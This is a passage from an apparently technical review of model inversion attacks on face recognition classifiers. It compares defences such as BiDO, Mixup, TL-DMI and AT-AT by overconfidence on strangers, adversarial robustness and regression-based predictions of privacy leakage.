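Across all nine models in the table, the correlation between confidence on strangers' faces and attack accuracy on FaceScrub is about −0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models. Overconfidence is therefore one way to resist an attack, but some defences work without it.

Mixup is the clearest counterexample. On both datasets, it had the lowest attack accuracy and was less confident about strangers than the undefended model. TL-DMI is also a reasonable counterexample, since its confidence was only slightly above the undefended model's. Trap-MID, which Zhang and colleagues also cite, is a weak one. On FaceScrub it was less confident than the undefended model but hardly resisted the attack, and on CelebA it resisted somewhat better but was more confident.

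BiDO+ gives the most direct evidence of how much BiDO's resistance depends on overconfidence, because it starts from a BiDO classifier and trains it to give strangers low confidence. On FaceScrub, this cut confidence in strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose by only three points. Most of BiDO's resistance there must therefore come from something else, despite the correlation of −0.96 across BiDO's eight versions. On CelebA, attack accuracy rose from 19% to 36% when BiDO+ removed the overconfidence. Test accuracy also rose by four points, which tends to increase leakage, so overconfidence may account for only part of that change.

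### Watchlists and locked doors

A watchlist camera that gives strangers a high probability of matching someone on the list raises false alarms or identifies an innocent person as a suspect. Peng and colleagues, who developed BiDO+, point out that an overconfident classifier in a face recognition lock might similarly let in an unauthorised person.

How serious this is depends on how well the top probability separates people on the list from strangers, not on average confidence, since an operator can raise the threshold. Zhang and colleagues report two measures of this separation. One is the share of strangers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of photographs of listed people. The other, the AUROC, is the chance that a random photograph of a listed person receives a higher top probability than a random photograph of a stranger.

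| Model | Strangers accepted (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.4 | 93.4 |
| BiDO | 23.0 | 94.5 |
| MIDRE | 27.8 | 89.5 |
| Negative label smoothing | 97.6 | 93.7 |

If 10,000 strangers like those in the test walked past a camera, the undefended model would wrongly match about 1,900 of them at this threshold, and the negatively smoothed model about 9,800. Both rates are too high for practical use. A real system would need a stricter threshold, which would also recognize fewer of the people on its list.

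The AUROC figures are less alarming. The BiDO and negatively smoothed models separate listed people from strangers slightly better than the undefended model does. The two results for negative smoothing are compatible if roughly one in twenty photographs of listed people gets a lower probability than almost every stranger, while the rest score well above most strangers. In that case, an AUROC of 93.7% implies that a threshold accepting 20% of strangers would still recognise at least 87% of the photographs of listed people, compared with about 95% for the undefended model. The damage is therefore worst for an operator who insists on recognising 95% of these photographs, or who keeps a threshold chosen for another model. Choosing a new threshold may not help if rounding has made many of the top probabilities identical.

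The evidence on BiDO is mixed. Peng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.2% for a BiDO face classifier and 89.5% for an ordinary one, a much larger loss than the table suggests. They also found that the problem grows during training. A developer would have to measure it on the model in use.

### Robustness to tiny changes

Some defended classifiers are also much easier to fool with small alterations to a photograph. Torp and colleagues measured this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three of which use the model's gradients. A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier names the person correctly under all four attacks.

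At the usual limit of 8/255 (eight brightness levels out of 255), every defence scored 0% or close to it, so the study also tested much smaller limits. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, with limits shown as fractions of the full pixel range.

| Model | Limit 0.0025 (0.64 of a level) | Limit 0.0005 (0.13 of a level) | Limit 0.00001 (0.003 of a level) |
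|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 12.2 | 89.9 | 96.0 |
| MID | 0.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| BiDO | 12.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| TL-DMI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

These limits are too small to describe many real attacks. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change it can hold is one level, or about 0.004. The undefended model already fails on 88% of photographs at 0.0025, so the defences take away little practical robustness against an attacker who has the weights.

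The results differ for an attacker who can only submit images and read scores, as in Square, one of the four attacks. At a perturbation size of 0.0025, the undefended model still recognised 89.4% of photographs under Square, compared with 33.4% for TL-DMI and 10.1% for AT-AT, the method that trains a network to react to invisible changes. At eight levels, Square defeated all three almost completely. The published measurements skip the range from one level to seven, where the difference between the models would matter most.

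### Predicting leakage from robustness

Robust accuracy is also useful as a predictor. Torp and colleagues fitted a beta regression, which suits outcomes between 0 and 1, to the 18 undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI classifiers from their earlier linear regression. With $\mu$ the expected attack accuracy under PPA, $t$ the test accuracy and $R_\epsilon$ the robust accuracy at limit $\epsilon$, the model is

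$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2R_{0.0025}+\beta_3R_{0.0005}+\beta_4R_{0.00001}$$

The full model had a pseudo-$R^2$, a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, of 0.952, and its predictions were off by 4.2 points on average. Test accuracy alone gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.49, and robust accuracy at 0.0005 alone gave 0.73. The full model estimates several coefficients from only 18 classifiers, so some of its close fit is probably overfitting.

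They used the coefficients to estimate how much lower robust accuracy is for each one-point reduction in leakage. Near the average leakage $\mu$, one point of robust accuracy changes expected leakage by $\beta\mu(1-\mu)$ points, so one point less leakage corresponds to $1/(\beta\mu(1-\mu))$ points less robust accuracy. The estimated reduction in robust accuracy is 0.31 points at the limit of 0.0025 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45), 5.4 points at 0.0005 (2.9 to 58.3) and 0.91 points at 0.00001 (0.60 to 1.93).

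The middle figure is misleading. It is large because it comes from dividing by a small coefficient, and the coefficient is small because robust accuracy at 0.0005 adds little once the regression includes the other two. The interval is so wide because the coefficient could be close to zero. The classifiers lost far less robust accuracy per point of leakage. MID lowered leakage by 49 points and robust accuracy at this limit by 13, a loss of about 0.26 points per point of leakage. For TL-DMI, the loss was about 1.3 points.

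### Testing the relationship on other models

Smith and colleagues applied the published coefficients to 32 other classifiers, trained with five newer defences, Mixup or adversarial training. The pseudo-$R^2$ dropped to 0.317, and the typical error was 34 points. Torp and colleagues had not expected the relationship to hold for defences that disrupt the attacker's gradient.

Adversarially trained models were the most extreme outliers. Robust accuracy at 0.0025 never exceeded 19.4% in the original 18 classifiers, but ranged from 63% to 89% in the adversarially trained ones. With the published coefficient of 12.8, a rise in robust accuracy from 5% to 89% multiplies the predicted odds of a successful reconstruction by more than 40,000. Regressions tend to be unreliable far beyond their data, and here the formula predicts near-certain success, which standard PPA does not achieve against these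 models.

Smith and colleagues then refitted the regression using 16 classifiers trained with no defence, MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, and tested it on the same 32 classifiers. They repeated this for four measures of leakage.

| Leakage measured with | Pseudo-$R^2$, 16 fitted models | Pseudo-$R^2$, 32 held-out models | Typical error on held-out models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA, ordinary evaluator | 0.818 | 0.598 | 28 |
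| Adapted PPA, ordinary evaluator | 0.736 | 0.655 | 21 |
| Standard PPA, robust evaluator | 0.730 | 0.701 | 16 |
| Adapted PPA, robust evaluator | 0.672 | 0.740 | 16 |

Predictions for the held-out models improve with each change, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that fixed attacks and a single evaluator had hidden a general relationship. The improvement is real evidence for this because the regression never used the held-out models. But the typical error is 16 points, so a predicted leakage of 30% could easily mean 15% or 45%, which is too imprecise for robust accuracy to replace an attack to measure leakage.

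It would also be circular to trust the robust evaluator because its scores fit the theory better, and then use those scores as evidence for the theory. Eight of the 32 held-out classifiers were adversarially trained, as was the robust evaluator, which gives much higher scores to reconstructions from those eight. Switching to it therefore moves the worst outliers towards the prediction. That would be an improvement if its scores matched human judgments of faces more closely, but nobody has tested whether they do.

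The refits also undermine the estimates of how much robustness is lost for a given reduction in leakage. The coefficient for the smallest limit was positive in the original regression but negative in all four refits, so more robustness at that limit now goes with less leakage. The coefficient for 0.0025 fell from 12.8 to between 2.7 and 4.7, which makes the estimated loss at that limit about three to five times higher. The general link between robustness and leakage holds up better than any particular estimate of the loss.

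### Alignment scores of defended models

Smith and colleagues also tested a predictor based on the alignment hypothesis. They computed alignment scores for the same models while attacking them with standard PPA, averaging 450 gradients per model. A regression on this score had a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.244 on the fitted models and 0.085 on the held-out ones, far below the results for robust accuracy.

The table shows why, using ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. Chance level for the alignment score is about 0.058. Robust accuracy and attack accuracy are percentages, and attack accuracy is the highest of the three PPA results under the robust evaluator.

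| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.0025 | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 | Alignment score | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.4 | 85.3 | 0.144 | 76.4 |
| MID | 0.6 | 77.0 | 0.101 | 36.4 |
| BiDO | 10.3 | 84.1 | 0.200 | 65.7 |
| TL-DMI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.034 | 33.8 |
| RoLSS | 0.9 | 74.4 | 0.180 | 58.1 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 1.3 | 72.1 | 0.192 | 46.9 |
| MIDRE | 3.9 | 85.0 | 0.140 | 55.2 |
| Trap-MID | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.011 | 65.5 |
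| Negative label smoothing | 6.8 | 78.4 | 0.216 | 47.6 |
| AT-AT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.021 | 4.2 |
| Mixup (0.4) | 0.0 | 78.9 | 0.077 | 71.9 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 89.1 | 92.0 | 0.420 | 97.0 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 84.8 | 87.7 | 0.393 | 96.0 |

Alignment corresponds to robustness quite well at the extremes. The three models with alignment scores below chance are the three that lose all robustness at 0.0005, and the two adversarially trained models have by far the highest scores. This fits the earlier theory that classifiers with poorly aligned gradients are very sensitive to changes that take an image off the face manifold.

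Leakage does not closely follow either robust accuracy or the alignment score. TL-DMI, Trap-MID and AT-AT are equally fragile at the two limits in the table, but the attack succeeds against them 34%, 66% and 4% of the time. Negative smoothing has a higher alignment score than the undefended model and similar robustness, but leaks much less. Unlike robust accuracy, the alignment score also depends on which inversion attack is used to measure it.

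### Mixup, and the question of cause

If privacy always came at the expense of robustness, every effective defence would pay about the same price. Zhang and colleagues compared Mixup at a strength of 2.5 with AT-AT by dividing the robust accuracy each method lost by the points of attack accuracy it removed:

$$\mathrm{Cost}_\epsilon=\frac{R_\epsilon(\text{undefended})-R_\epsilon(\text{defended})}{A(\text{undefended})-A(\text{defended})}$$

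Here $A$ is attack accuracy under standard PPA. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub at a limit of 0.0005, Mixup lowered robust accuracy from 84.7% to 75.6%, a ratio of 0.12, and AT-AT lowered it to zero, a ratio of 1.30. Across both datasets and both networks, the ratio ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for Mixup. For AT-AT it ranged from 1.30 to 1.78, excluding the DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, where AT-AT gave too little protection for the ratio to mean much.

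Mixup's advantage disappears at the larger limit of 0.0025. Zhang and colleagues excluded this limit from the comparison because most of the undefended models were failing there. The exception was a DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub, which kept 26.0% robust accuracy with no defence. Both Mixup and AT-AT reduced it to zero, so the same formula gives 0.36 for Mixup and 0.40 for AT-AT. This limit also has the largest coefficient in the regression by Torp and colleagues. Mixup therefore still has the trade-off, although it gives up much less robustness to the smallest changes. The formula's result for Mixup also depends on using standard PPA, and it would rise if an adapted attack recovered more faces.

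Torp and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions do not prove causation, and rely on the randomised trial of AT-AT for causal evidence. That trial did not include the other defences, and it does not show that every loss of robustness protects faces. Trap-MID lost all its robust accuracy at changes of 0.0025 and 0.0005, as AT-AT did, but still leaked about two-thirds of the time under the adapted attack. At 0.00001, Trap-MID kept a robust accuracy of 85.6% and AT-AT only 11.9%, so protection may depend on fragility at the very smallest changes.

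Scores that change steeply and irregularly could also produce the correlation, because they make a network both easy to fool and hard for a gradient-based attack to search. To separate the explanations, researchers could train a TL-DMI classifier further to make it more robust, without raising its test accuracy, and check whether the attack becomes more successful again. Neither Torp and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues report such a test.

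Greater robustness might help privacy when the attacker cannot see the weights. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes a method that gives the same prediction for every input within a small neighbourhood of the one submitted, so an attacker who can only query the model learns little from small changes to an image. An attacker with the weights could bypass this by computing gradients directly, so the method does not contradict the trade-off found in white-box attacks.
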